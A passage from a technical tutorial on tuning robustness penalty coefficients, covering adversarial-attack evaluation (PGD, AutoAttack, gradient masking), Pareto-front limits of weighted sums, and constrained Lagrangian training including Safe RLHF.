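
The statistical guarantee for an approved setting covers one trained model and one distribution of inputs. In the worked example, the engineer can say that the procedure had at most a 5% chance of approving any model whose failure rate exceeds 5% on prompts drawn like the calibration prompts. As Farzaneh and Simeone point out, this doesn't mean that the chosen setting is the best one, never fails, or performs equally well under all conditions. A model that fails on 3% of prompts overall might fail on 30% of prompts in one language if few calibration prompts were in that language.

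If the failures come from an attack, the guarantee covers only that attack. A new attacker who studies the model and searches for prompts that defeat it draws from a different distribution, so the p-value of 0.0013 has no bearing on how often that attacker succeeds.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a model retrained with the same β, because the new seed produces a different model. To evaluate the coefficient itself, the engineer has to treat training runs as the sample. If five runs with new seeds all meet the limit, the share of future runs that would meet it could still be as low as 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that at least 90% of runs meet the limit, at the same confidence level, would take 29 runs without a failure. Few projects can train that many models, so it is usually more practical to test each retrained model on fresh calibration data before deploying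 it.

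## Checking robustness against attacks not used in the selection

More test images and seeds make an estimate of robust accuracy more precise, but they don't correct the error from a weak attack. If the attack misses adversarial examples, the estimate is too high, and a sweep may pick the setting whose adversarial examples are hardest for that attack to find.

### Upper and lower bounds

An image is truly robust at a radius ε if the model classifies it correctly and gives the same answer everywhere in its ε-ball. An attack can only disprove this, so accuracy under attack counts every truly robust image plus those that the attack failed to break. Certificates err in the other direction, because a method may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust. For the same model, images and type of change,

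certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The two bounds can be close together or far apart. For one CIFAR-10 model in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the true robust accuracy lies between 69.9% and 76.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but between 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, has a more extreme case on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. A model trained with the certified method TAPS has 98.52% certified accuracy and 98.58% accuracy under attack, so its true robustness is almost exactly known. A model trained with EDAC, an adversarial method, has 98.95% accuracy under attack but almost 0% certified accuracy. The verifier found almost no proofs for the EDAC model, but this doesn't show that the model is weak. We can't tell which model is more robust, because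 neither model's certified accuracy is above the other's accuracy under attack.

A weak attack can distort a sweep because the amount by which it overstates robustness usually depends on the coefficient. If the error were the same at every setting, it would do little harm, since the ranking would not change. In the ResNet10 sweep described earlier, accuracy under the single-step attack exceeded accuracy under the twenty-step attack by 24.6 points at β = 0.1 and by only 4.1 at β = 15. Between β = 0.1 and β = 5, accuracy rises by 9 points under the single-step attack and by 28 under the twenty-step attack. Anyone who saw only the single-step results would conclude that a small penalty gives up little robustness.

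### PGD and AutoAttack

In symbols, each step of PGD updates the current change δ to the image:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss), −ε, ε )

The sign determines whether PGD raises or lowers each colour value, α is the step size, and clip is the projection back into the ε-ball. To judge a PGD result, a reader needs to know the number of steps, the step size, the loss and the number of restarts from random points. For example, ten steps of 2/255 can travel 20/255, enough to cross an ε-ball that is 16/255 wide, while ten steps of 0.5/255 can travel only 5/255, too little to get from the centre to the edge.

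In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier. With robust models, some images take thousands of steps, and the long-standing advice is to run at least 1,000. Often the extra steps achieve nothing, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to cycle through the same few points on the edge of the perturbation ball. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when a point repeats, which gives exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer steps.

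This cycling also weakens a common check. *MemLoss* (2025) raises the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 on a TRADES-based model and, because accuracy falls only from 52.23% to 52.10%, concludes that the attack has reached its full potential. But an attack stuck in a cycle levels off too, so the plateau shows only that more steps of the same attack won't help, not that no adversarial examples remain.

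AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on differences between the raw class scores, called logits. A common variant, APGD-T, aims at particular wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
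- Square changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's outputs but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The attacks need no tuning, so an evaluator cannot accidentally weaken them with a poor step size. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower under this test.

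The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores varies too much for a fixed correction to convert one into the other. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the ensemble of attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. But for one CIFAR-10 model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, accuracy is 51.31% under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

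### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. It can happen even without training. Suppose the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's in a two-class model, and we multiply both logits by 100. Every prediction stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. But the gap is now 500, and the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the model would appear almost perfectly robust.

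This is an example of vanishing gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review, lists it with two other causes identified by Athalye and colleagues: shattered gradients, which are missing or misleading, and stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence is random. Robust training can unintentionally produce misleading gradients by making the loss so rugged around each image that the local slope is a poor guide.

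### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES sometimes masks gradients, depending on the coefficient, the batch size, the learning rate and the seed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255, ten times for each combination of settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. PGD has full access to the gradients and Square has none, so PGD should not do so much worse.

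| β | Unstable runs, batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These runs used a learning rate of 0.1. With a batch size of 128, lowering the rate to 0.01 removed the instability at β = 3, but all ten runs at β = 1 were still unstable. Instability was less common on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. These counts don't prove that any setting is safe, since zero unstable runs out of ten is consistent with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

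At β = 3 and a batch size of 256, stable runs averaged 24.4% accuracy under PGD and 20.1% under AutoAttack. Unstable runs averaged 27.6% under PGD and 12.9% under AutoAttack. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD overstated robustness by about 4 percentage points in the stable runs and 15 in the unstable ones. Someone who trained several seeds and kept the one with the best PGD score would tend to keep an unstable model.

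The effect on a sweep is clearest in a smaller experiment in which Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training and did three runs per coefficient.

| β | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Unstable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% | 0 of 3 |

Under PGD, β = 1 dominates β = 3. Compared with β = 6, it has 7 points more clean accuracy and only 0.6 points less robustness. Most selection rules would therefore choose β = 1, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is below 5%.

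Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES penalty, which does not use the label. During training, an attack alters each image to move the model's output away from its output on the clean image, while the model learns to keep the two outputs close. The model can do this by becoming hard to attack with gradients instead of becoming robust. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

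They detect unstable epochs with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the loss could rise within the ε-ball if the gradient at the point where PGD stopped held everywhere. A value near zero means the attack has converged. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped while PGD accuracy barely changed. When FOSC passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which brought the gap between PGD and AutoAttack back to 4.5 points. FOSC takes little extra computation because validation already computes the gradients, but it cannot detect vanishing gradients. In the example with multiplied logits, the gradient is zero, so FOSC is also zero and the attack appears to have converged.

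The robustness of TRADES models is sometimes overstated by less than this. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained TRADES models on CIFAR-10 with β = 3, 6 and 9. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 2.7 to 3.2 points higher than under AutoAttack at all three values, and both attacks ranked the coefficients in the same order.

### When the best setting depends on the attack

Even without an obvious collapse like the one at β = 1, two reasonable attacks can favour different coefficients. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, add a term that rewards a wide gap between the probability of the right class, p_y, and the probabilities p_k of the others. For C classes, it is

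√( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / (C − 1) ).

Training subtracts β times this term from the adversarial loss, but only for attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. The next table gives averages over three runs of WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. CW is twenty-step PGD with a different loss, named after Carlini and Wagner.

| β | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.75% | 56.77% | 57.07% | 53.16% |
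| 2 | 86.52% | **56.84%** | 57.19% | 53.44% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 56.78% | 57.49% | **53.57%** |
| 4 | 85.78% | 56.69% | 57.49% | 53.39% |
| 5 | 85.59% | 56.37% | **57.81%** | 52.73% |

The best β is 2 under PGD, 3 under AutoAttack and 5 under CW. PGD scores span less than half a point, and the lead of β = 2 over β = 3 is within the variation between seeds. AutoAttack scores rise by 0.4 points up to β = 3 and then fall by 0.8, which are large changes compared with standard deviations of about 0.1. From β = 4 to β = 5, accuracy rises under CW but falls under AutoAttack, so the gain under CW probably isn't real robustness. PGD also understates the benefit of the method. Compared with adversarial training without the extra term, β = 3 improves accuracy by 0.5 points under PGD and 1.65 under AutoAttack.

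Fakorede and colleagues chose β = 3 as a good balance between clean and robust accuracy. When they added the same term to TRADES, β = 3 gave the best robustness under both PGD and AutoAttack, so the two attacks sometimes lead to the same choice of β.

The disagreement is larger in Ye and colleagues' own method, which mixes three gradients at each training step. A setting R limits how far the mixture can move from equal weights. On CIFAR-10, raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 increased accuracy under PGD from 56.51% to 59.23%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96% and clean accuracy by 4 points. Both settings are therefore on the Pareto front when robustness is measured with PGD, but R = 0.8 dominates when it is measured with AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, which may have widened the gap between the two attacks.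 On CIFAR-100, R = 1.0 gave the best results under both attacks.

### Transfer and query attacks

Some attackers cannot see a model's gradients. In a transfer attack, they alter images to fool their own models, called surrogates, and hope the same images fool the target. In a query attack, they send many inputs to the target and use its answers to guide the search for an image that fools it. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tested how ordinary training settings affect robustness to each kind of attack.

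They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time. The learning rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.4. For each kind of attack, they used 1,000 test images and a radius of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries per image. Results are averages over three runs.

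| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate made models more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The changes were largest for ensembles that averaged the outputs of three models, each trained on a third of the data. Their accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 2% at a learning rate of 0.4 to 66% at 0.001, while their accuracy under the query attack fell from 48% at 0.1 to 20% at 0.0001. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the changes were smaller. Weight decay, itself a penalty coefficient, also had opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness.

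Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness. A low learning rate produces a model whose loss changes more abruptly around each image. Its gradients then differ from those of the surrogates, so adversarial examples made on the surrogates transfer less well. But a smaller change is enough to fool the model, which makes a direct search easier.

The 48% is only an upper bound. Under the query attack, the same training setup keeps no more than about 13%, and PGD with full access would probably bring it close to zero, as it usually does for models without robust training. All ten surrogates also used the default learning rate of 0.1, so part of the gain may come from the mismatch with the target.

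To balance robustness against the transfer and query attacks, they searched 100 combinations of settings with NSGA-II, an evolutionary search method, and scored each by its clean accuracy and the lower of its two robust accuracies. The best single model had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training had about the same clean accuracy, but its accuracy was 18 points higher under the transfer attack and 38 points higher under the query attack.

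### A two-stage evaluation

These results suggest using an attack that takes little compute to shortlist candidates, and stronger attacks to choose among them. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) similarly uses PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training, then APGD-CE and AutoAttack on the final models. The steps for a penalty sweep are as follows.

1. **Assign the attacks before the sweep.** The plan names the cheap attack, the stronger ones for the finalists, and one family that will play no part in the selection. AutoAttack already contains Square, so an engineer who uses it for the finalists needs something else for the last role, such as a transfer attack.

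2. **Rank the settings with the cheap attack.** Twenty-step PGD on the selection set is usually enough. A setting can safely drop out if its score here is below another setting's score under all the attacks combined, because further attacks can only lower it. If one ResNet10 model kept 40% under stronger attacks, for example, those at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would need no further tests, since they scored at most 35.27% under PGD. If there is a floor on clean accuracy, the comparison applies only among settings that meet it.

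3. **Attack the finalists harder.** The engineer runs AutoAttack and at least one adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the particular defence. If the penalty flattens one loss, for instance, the adaptive attack should use another. An image counts as robust only if it survives everything. Averages over attacks can mislead here. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types in which average robustness improved while worst-case robustness stayed below random guessing.

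4. **Look for signs of masking.** Accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can truly keep more than the share of the largest class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. At 255/255, any image can become any other, and accuracy should be zero unless the model gives every image the same answer. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine reading of ballots, one network kept 16% at that radius under an iterative attack, which exposed masking. Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does much better than PGD. Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking, and *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure that covers every kind of model.

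5. **Run the reserved attack once.** The engineer applies it to the chosen model on the final test set and reports the result with the others. Like the final test set, the reserved attack works only once, so a new choice made after a poor score needs a different one.

Running 1,000 steps of PGD on 5,000 selection images takes 5 million forward and backward passes, about 5% of the roughly 99 million needed for 200 epochs of ten-step adversarial training on 45,000 images. In a sweep of seven coefficients, it is often practical to attack every final model this way and skip the ranking. Attacking the checkpoint from every epoch would take ten times as much compute as training, so choosing checkpoints still requires an attack that takes less compute. Because that attack may favour a checkpoint with masked gradients, it helps to keep several checkpoints from each run and compare them under AutoAttack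 before choosing one.

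## Trade-offs a weighted sum cannot reach, and training under a constraint

Stronger attacks and fresh data help an engineer choose among the models a sweep has produced, but they can't supply a more suitable model that the sweep missed. A weighted sum can miss such a model however closely the engineer spaces the coefficients.

### Three models

Suppose a network can end up as one of three models, and training finds the one with the lowest clean error + β · robust error.

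| Model | Clean error | Robust error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 10 + 60β |
| B | 20% | 52% | 20 + 52β |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30 + 40β |

None of the three dominates another, and B is the most robust choice for someone who can accept a clean error of up to 25%. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if

20 + 52β < 10 + 60β, which means β > 1.25,

and a lower one than C only if

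20 + 52β < 30 + 40β, which means β < 0.83.

No coefficient meets both conditions. Training produces A when β is below 1 and C when it is above 1. At exactly 1, A and C tie at 70, while B has 72.

This is because a weighted sum trades the two errors at a constant rate. Its value at the midpoint between A and C, (20, 50), is therefore halfway between its values at A and C. B has the same clean error as the midpoint but a higher robust error, so for any positive β its sum is above that halfway value and exceeds the sum for at least one of A and C. Moving from A to B adds ten points of clean error and lowers robust error by 8 points, while moving from B to C adds another ten and lowers it by 12, so the front curves inward at B.

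*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous range of solutions. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best solution is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. No value of β makes this solution the minimum of the weighted sum cos x + β sin x. For every β below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for every β above 1, it is at x = 0, where cos x is at its maximum.

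### What an engineer would see

Such a gap shows up in a sweep when neighbouring coefficients give very different results. With the three models above, β = 0.9 gives A, with a clean error of 10%, and β = 1.1 gives C, with 30%. On an ordinary trade-off curve, coefficients between these two would give intermediate results, but here 0.95 would give A again and 1.05 would give C.

A jump may also appear because one run failed or had an unlucky seed, so the engineer should repeat the runs on both sides of the jump with new seeds. The coefficients may also be too far apart, as β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 probably were in the ResNet10 sweep. A perfectly straight stretch of the front also produces a jump, because all its points tie at a single coefficient.

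Trade-off plots usually show accuracies, but training minimises losses, and a front that curves outward in one can curve inward in the other. An inward curve in the accuracies is therefore weak evidence that a weighted sum cannot reach some trade-offs. Plotting the two training losses is a better check.

If the gap is real, some methods can aim at a point inside it. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, tried 100 random weightings on an artificial problem whose front curves inward, and the weighted sums could not cover it. Their own method confines each run to a different range of ratios between the losses, and ten runs spread out along the front. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, let the user set the exact ratio. In the three-model example, setting the robust error to 2.6 times the clean error would identify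 B.

### Evidence from multi-task learning

Most research on this limit comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses. A clean loss with a robustness penalty has the same form. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, asked when weighted sums allow "full exploration", meaning that every point on the Pareto front is the optimum for some set of weights.

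Hu and colleagues studied linear networks with a shared layer of q units, followed by a separate output layer for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, the shared layer is large enough for every task to reach its lowest possible training loss at the same time, so the Pareto front is a single point, and any set of positive weights will find it. If q is smaller than k, the layer is too small to minimize every task's loss at once. For q = 1 and q = k − 1, they show that the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Where two surfaces meet, they can form a valley, and no set of weights reaches a Pareto-optimal point at the bottom of it. These points tend to be balanced, with no task's loss very low or very high.

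For q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if one can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. When the predictions are random, the chance that this is possible falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows. Hu and colleagues tested a case that fails the condition, using a single shared unit to predict three robot-arm torques. They trained with 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, while two specialised optimisers reached the middle.

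This demonstration is clear, but it has little bearing on a sweep over one penalty. With only two tasks, flipping one sign always removes a negative correlation, so by Hu and colleagues' condition weighted sums reach the whole front. The limitation they found matters when an engineer combines three or more losses, such as a clean loss and two penalties. Their encouraging result about capacity also does not carry over directly, because each of their tasks has its own output, while the clean and robust losses are computed from the same output. If classes overlap within the perturbation radius, as in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the two losses conflict however large the network is.

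### Choosing between two models at random

Hu and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to keep two models and pick one at random for each input. The expected losses are then the average of the two models' losses. Choosing A or C with equal probability gives

clean error (10 + 30)/2 = 20% and robust error (60 + 40)/2 = 50%.

This beats B, which has the same clean error and a robust error of 52%. Other probabilities give the other points on the line from A to C, so randomising replaces every inward curve with a straight line.

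An average over two models is acceptable when only the total number of errors matters, as it might for a filter that sorts millions of images, but not when every answer has to come from a model that meets a limit. If the limit on robust error is 55%, the mixture meets it, but half of the answers come from A, which doesn't.

An attacker who can resubmit an image until A answers will also succeed on at least 60% of images. If the images that fool A and those that fool C don't overlap, the attacker will eventually succeed on all of them. Assigning each user one model permanently prevents this, but then half of the users always get the less robust model.

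### Do specialised optimisers do better?

A specialised multi-task optimiser computes a separate gradient for each loss and decides at every step how to combine them, for example by finding a direction that lowers all the losses at once. Two studies from 2022 found that these methods did not outperform weighted sums in practice, which suggests that weighted sums do not often miss good solutions.

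Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised multi-task optimisers with the plain sum of the losses, trained with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. The plain sum matched or beat the specialised optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings, and it avoided the extra memory and computing time needed for a separate gradient for each loss. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisation, which an engineer can add more simply. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, likewise found no improvement over what traditional optimisation could achieve in large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks.

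These findings are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, who call Xin and colleagues' experiments highly valuable and say they don't aim to refute them. Hu and colleagues proved that unreachable points exist in small linear networks. The 2022 studies showed that on common benchmarks, existing alternatives did no better than a well-tuned weighted sum. That could be because large networks have few unreachable points, or because the specialised optimisers don't find them either. Hu and colleagues also point out that Xin and colleagues' theory assumes convexity, so it can't explain why weighted sums work well in modern networks.

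The practical evidence favours starting with a well-tuned sweep of the penalty coefficient. A specialised method is worth trying if a gap remains after adding coefficients and seeds, and if a model inside the gap would be useful.

### Minimising one loss under a limit on the other

Constrained training replaces the coefficient with a limit:

minimise the clean loss, subject to robust loss ≤ c.

In the example, setting c = 55% rules out A, and B is the answer because it has lower clean error than C. Applying an accuracy floor after a sweep could not have found B, because the floor only filters models the sweep has already produced.

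The usual way to train under a limit is the Lagrangian method. It minimises

clean loss + λ · (g − c),

where g is the current value of the limited loss and λ, the multiplier, takes the place of the penalty coefficient. After each training step, or every few steps, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − c)).

If the model exceeds the limit, g − c is positive and λ grows. If the model is below the limit, λ shrinks, which gives the clean loss relatively more weight in training. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the model for a higher robust loss.

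The next table shows the method applied to the three models with c = 55, η = 0.08 and a starting multiplier of zero, assuming that training finds the best of the three models in every round.

| Round | λ | Model found | g | g − c | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 60 | 5 | 0 + 0.08 · 5 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | A | 60 | 5 | 0.4 + 0.08 · 5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | A | 60 | 5 | 0.8 + 0.08 · 5 = 1.2 |
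| 4 | 1.2 | C | 40 | −15 | 1.2 − 0.08 · 15 = 0 |

After the fourth round λ is back at zero and the cycle repeats. The method never reaches B because, for any given λ, the term λc is the same for all three models. Minimizing the Lagrangian therefore gives the same model as minimizing a weighted sum with β = λ, and no such sum gives B. A smaller η makes λ swing less widely around 1, but the model still alternates between A and C.

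Over the four rounds, the clean error averages 15% and the robust error averages 55%, which is exactly the limit. The method has in effect found a random mixture that uses A three quarters of the time and C the rest. But the engineer deploys only one model, and whether it meets the limit depends on when training stops. The best single model that meets the limit has a clean error of 20%, while the Lagrangian's optimum corresponds to 15%, so the duality gap is five points.

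### Adding a curved penalty

An augmented Lagrangian can close the gap by making the cost of a violation grow faster than the violation itself. One common version, used by Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, minimises

clean loss + α · max(0, g − c + λ/(2α))² − λ²/(4α),

where α sets the strength of the curved term. When λ is zero, this is the clean loss plus α times the square of any violation. With α = 0.5, the three models score as follows:

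- A: 10 + 0.5 · 5² = 22.5
- B: 20 + 0 = 20
- C: 30 + 0 = 30

B now has the lowest score and meets the limit, so λ stays at zero and training settles at B. Any α above 0.4 gives the same result. C beat B in the weighted sum because it was far below the limit, but it gets no credit for that here.

A straight penalty also works in this example if it applies only above the limit. With the objective clean error + β · max(0, g − 55), A scores 10 + 5β, B scores 20 and C scores 30, so every β above 2 selects B. A fixed coefficient can therefore reach B too if the loss includes the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism of fixed coefficients.

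In the problem with cos x and sin x, Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain Lagrangian method does not converge. They then used a PI controller, which adjusts the multiplier according to both the current and the accumulated constraint violation. This is equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian. With strong enough damping, it found the right solution at every limit they tested, but it adds another setting to tune. Constraint values measured on small batches of data are also noisy, which can keep the multiplier from settling.

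### Why the gap may be small in large networks

Three isolated models are an extreme case, and the gap may be much smaller for flexible networks. The argument for this goes back to Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro's 2020 work on constrained learning. *AL-CoLe* (2025) describes their approach as treating the training problem as an approximation to a convex problem over functions.

Suppose training could choose any function from images to class probabilities, including functions that no particular network can represent. Because cross-entropy is convex, averaging the outputs of two such functions on every image gives a loss that is at most the average of their losses. This holds at every perturbed version of an image, so it also holds for the worst-case loss in adversarial training. There is therefore always a single function at least as good as a random mixture of the two. As a result, the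 front of the two losses can't curve inward, and the duality gap is zero as long as some function stays strictly below the limit.

A real network can represent only some functions, but if it can closely approximate any function, the gap should be small. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, proves a version of this result in which the size of the gap depends mainly on how far the network falls short of representing every possible distribution over answers. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), which trains models to forget chosen data, says that the conditions may not hold exactly but that modern models are expressive enough to come close.

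The argument is plausible, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the size of the gap, because nobody can measure how closely a given network approximates an ideal function. It applies to convex losses, not to error rates like those of A, B and C. It also describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is no longer convex when the optimization is over a network's weights, so practical methods alternate between approximate updates.

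The same argument also supports ordinary sweeps. If the front doesn't curve inward, a weighted sum can reach its points too, and an adaptive multiplier's main advantage is that it can find the right coefficient in one run. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, applied constrained learning to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Raising the method's trade-off parameter lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy with both networks tested, as raising β does.

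Ramirez and colleagues tested how much easier it is to hit a target by training under a constraint than by tuning a penalty. Their classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next, about 2.15, gave at least 75%. When they trained under the constraint, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them hit the target with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty coefficient that met the requirement.

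This shows that the step size needs much less precision than the coefficient, but not that a fixed coefficient would fail. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable one. They also describe an experiment on removing network weights that took seven runs with fixed coefficients to reach a target of 50%, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. A constrained method can do this in one run. In their own timings, constrained training added about 5% to the time per run in one task and less than 2% in the other.

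### Adaptive multipliers in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that score well with a reward model, which the developers first train on people's preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated these preferences into helpfulness, scored by a reward model, and harm, scored by a cost model that gave harmful answers positive values. They trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. They would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but considered this too difficult with reinforcement learning.

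They started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared their adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

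The result is encouraging for adaptive multipliers, but it doesn't show why they helped. If a multiplier settles at some value, training with that value fixed should lead to a similar model, so either the best weight was missing from the list or changing the weight during training helped. Dai and colleagues also report that the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. Those rounds added new preference data and, from the second round, prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't all be due to the multiplier.

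*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, constrain the whole distribution of costs, or turn the problem into supervised learning. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, returned to a fixed coefficient but applied it only when the average cost was above the limit, like the straight penalty that selected B. They object that a Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average over training, as happened in the cycle between A and C.

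Their guarantee comes from comparing a model that meets the limit, and so has no penalty, with one that breaks it. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the second model's reward can be at most R higher. Its reward minus the penalty can match or exceed the first model's only if the penalty, λ times the violation, is at most R, so the violation is at most R/λ. With R = 10, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 requires a coefficient of 100. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed coefficient without calculating this bound, so their experiments don't rely on the guarantee. People preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but it also had a new cost model, so this result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

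The comparison by Hounie and colleagues is more informative. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests while staying close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. They compared three methods: a fixed penalty, a single adaptive multiplier for the average violation, and a separate multiplier for each training example. The third method used an augmented Lagrangian. The table shows some of their results on held-out data, where a lower KL divergence means less drift from the helpful model.

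| Method | KL divergence | Answers classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient of 5 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 71% ± 9 |
| Single multiplier, limit of −0.32 | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 53% ± 10 |
| Single multiplier, limit of −0.24 | 5 ± 1 | 78% ± 30 |
| One multiplier per example | 0.2 ± 0.08 | 96% ± 2 |

On the averages, neither single-multiplier version dominates the fixed coefficient or is dominated by it. Only separate multipliers bring a clear improvement. An average can hide serious failures, because a violation of 0.3 on one prompt and a margin of 0.5 on another average out to a margin of 0.1. Hounie and colleagues therefore also measured the average over the worst 5% of examples, which was 0.32 with the fixed penalty, 0.31 with the single multiplier and 0.09 with separate ones. In another task, ranking search results, they found that raising the fixed penalty shrank moderate violations but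 large ones persisted.

With separate multipliers, the limit on a mislabelled example may be impossible to meet, and its multiplier will then keep growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore also let training relax individual limits, subject to a penalty set by a coefficient, β. This means the engineer is again choosing a point on a trade-off curve by setting a coefficient. At β = 20, 77% of answers were harmless, with a KL divergence of 0.12. At β = 10, the figures were 60% and 0.087.

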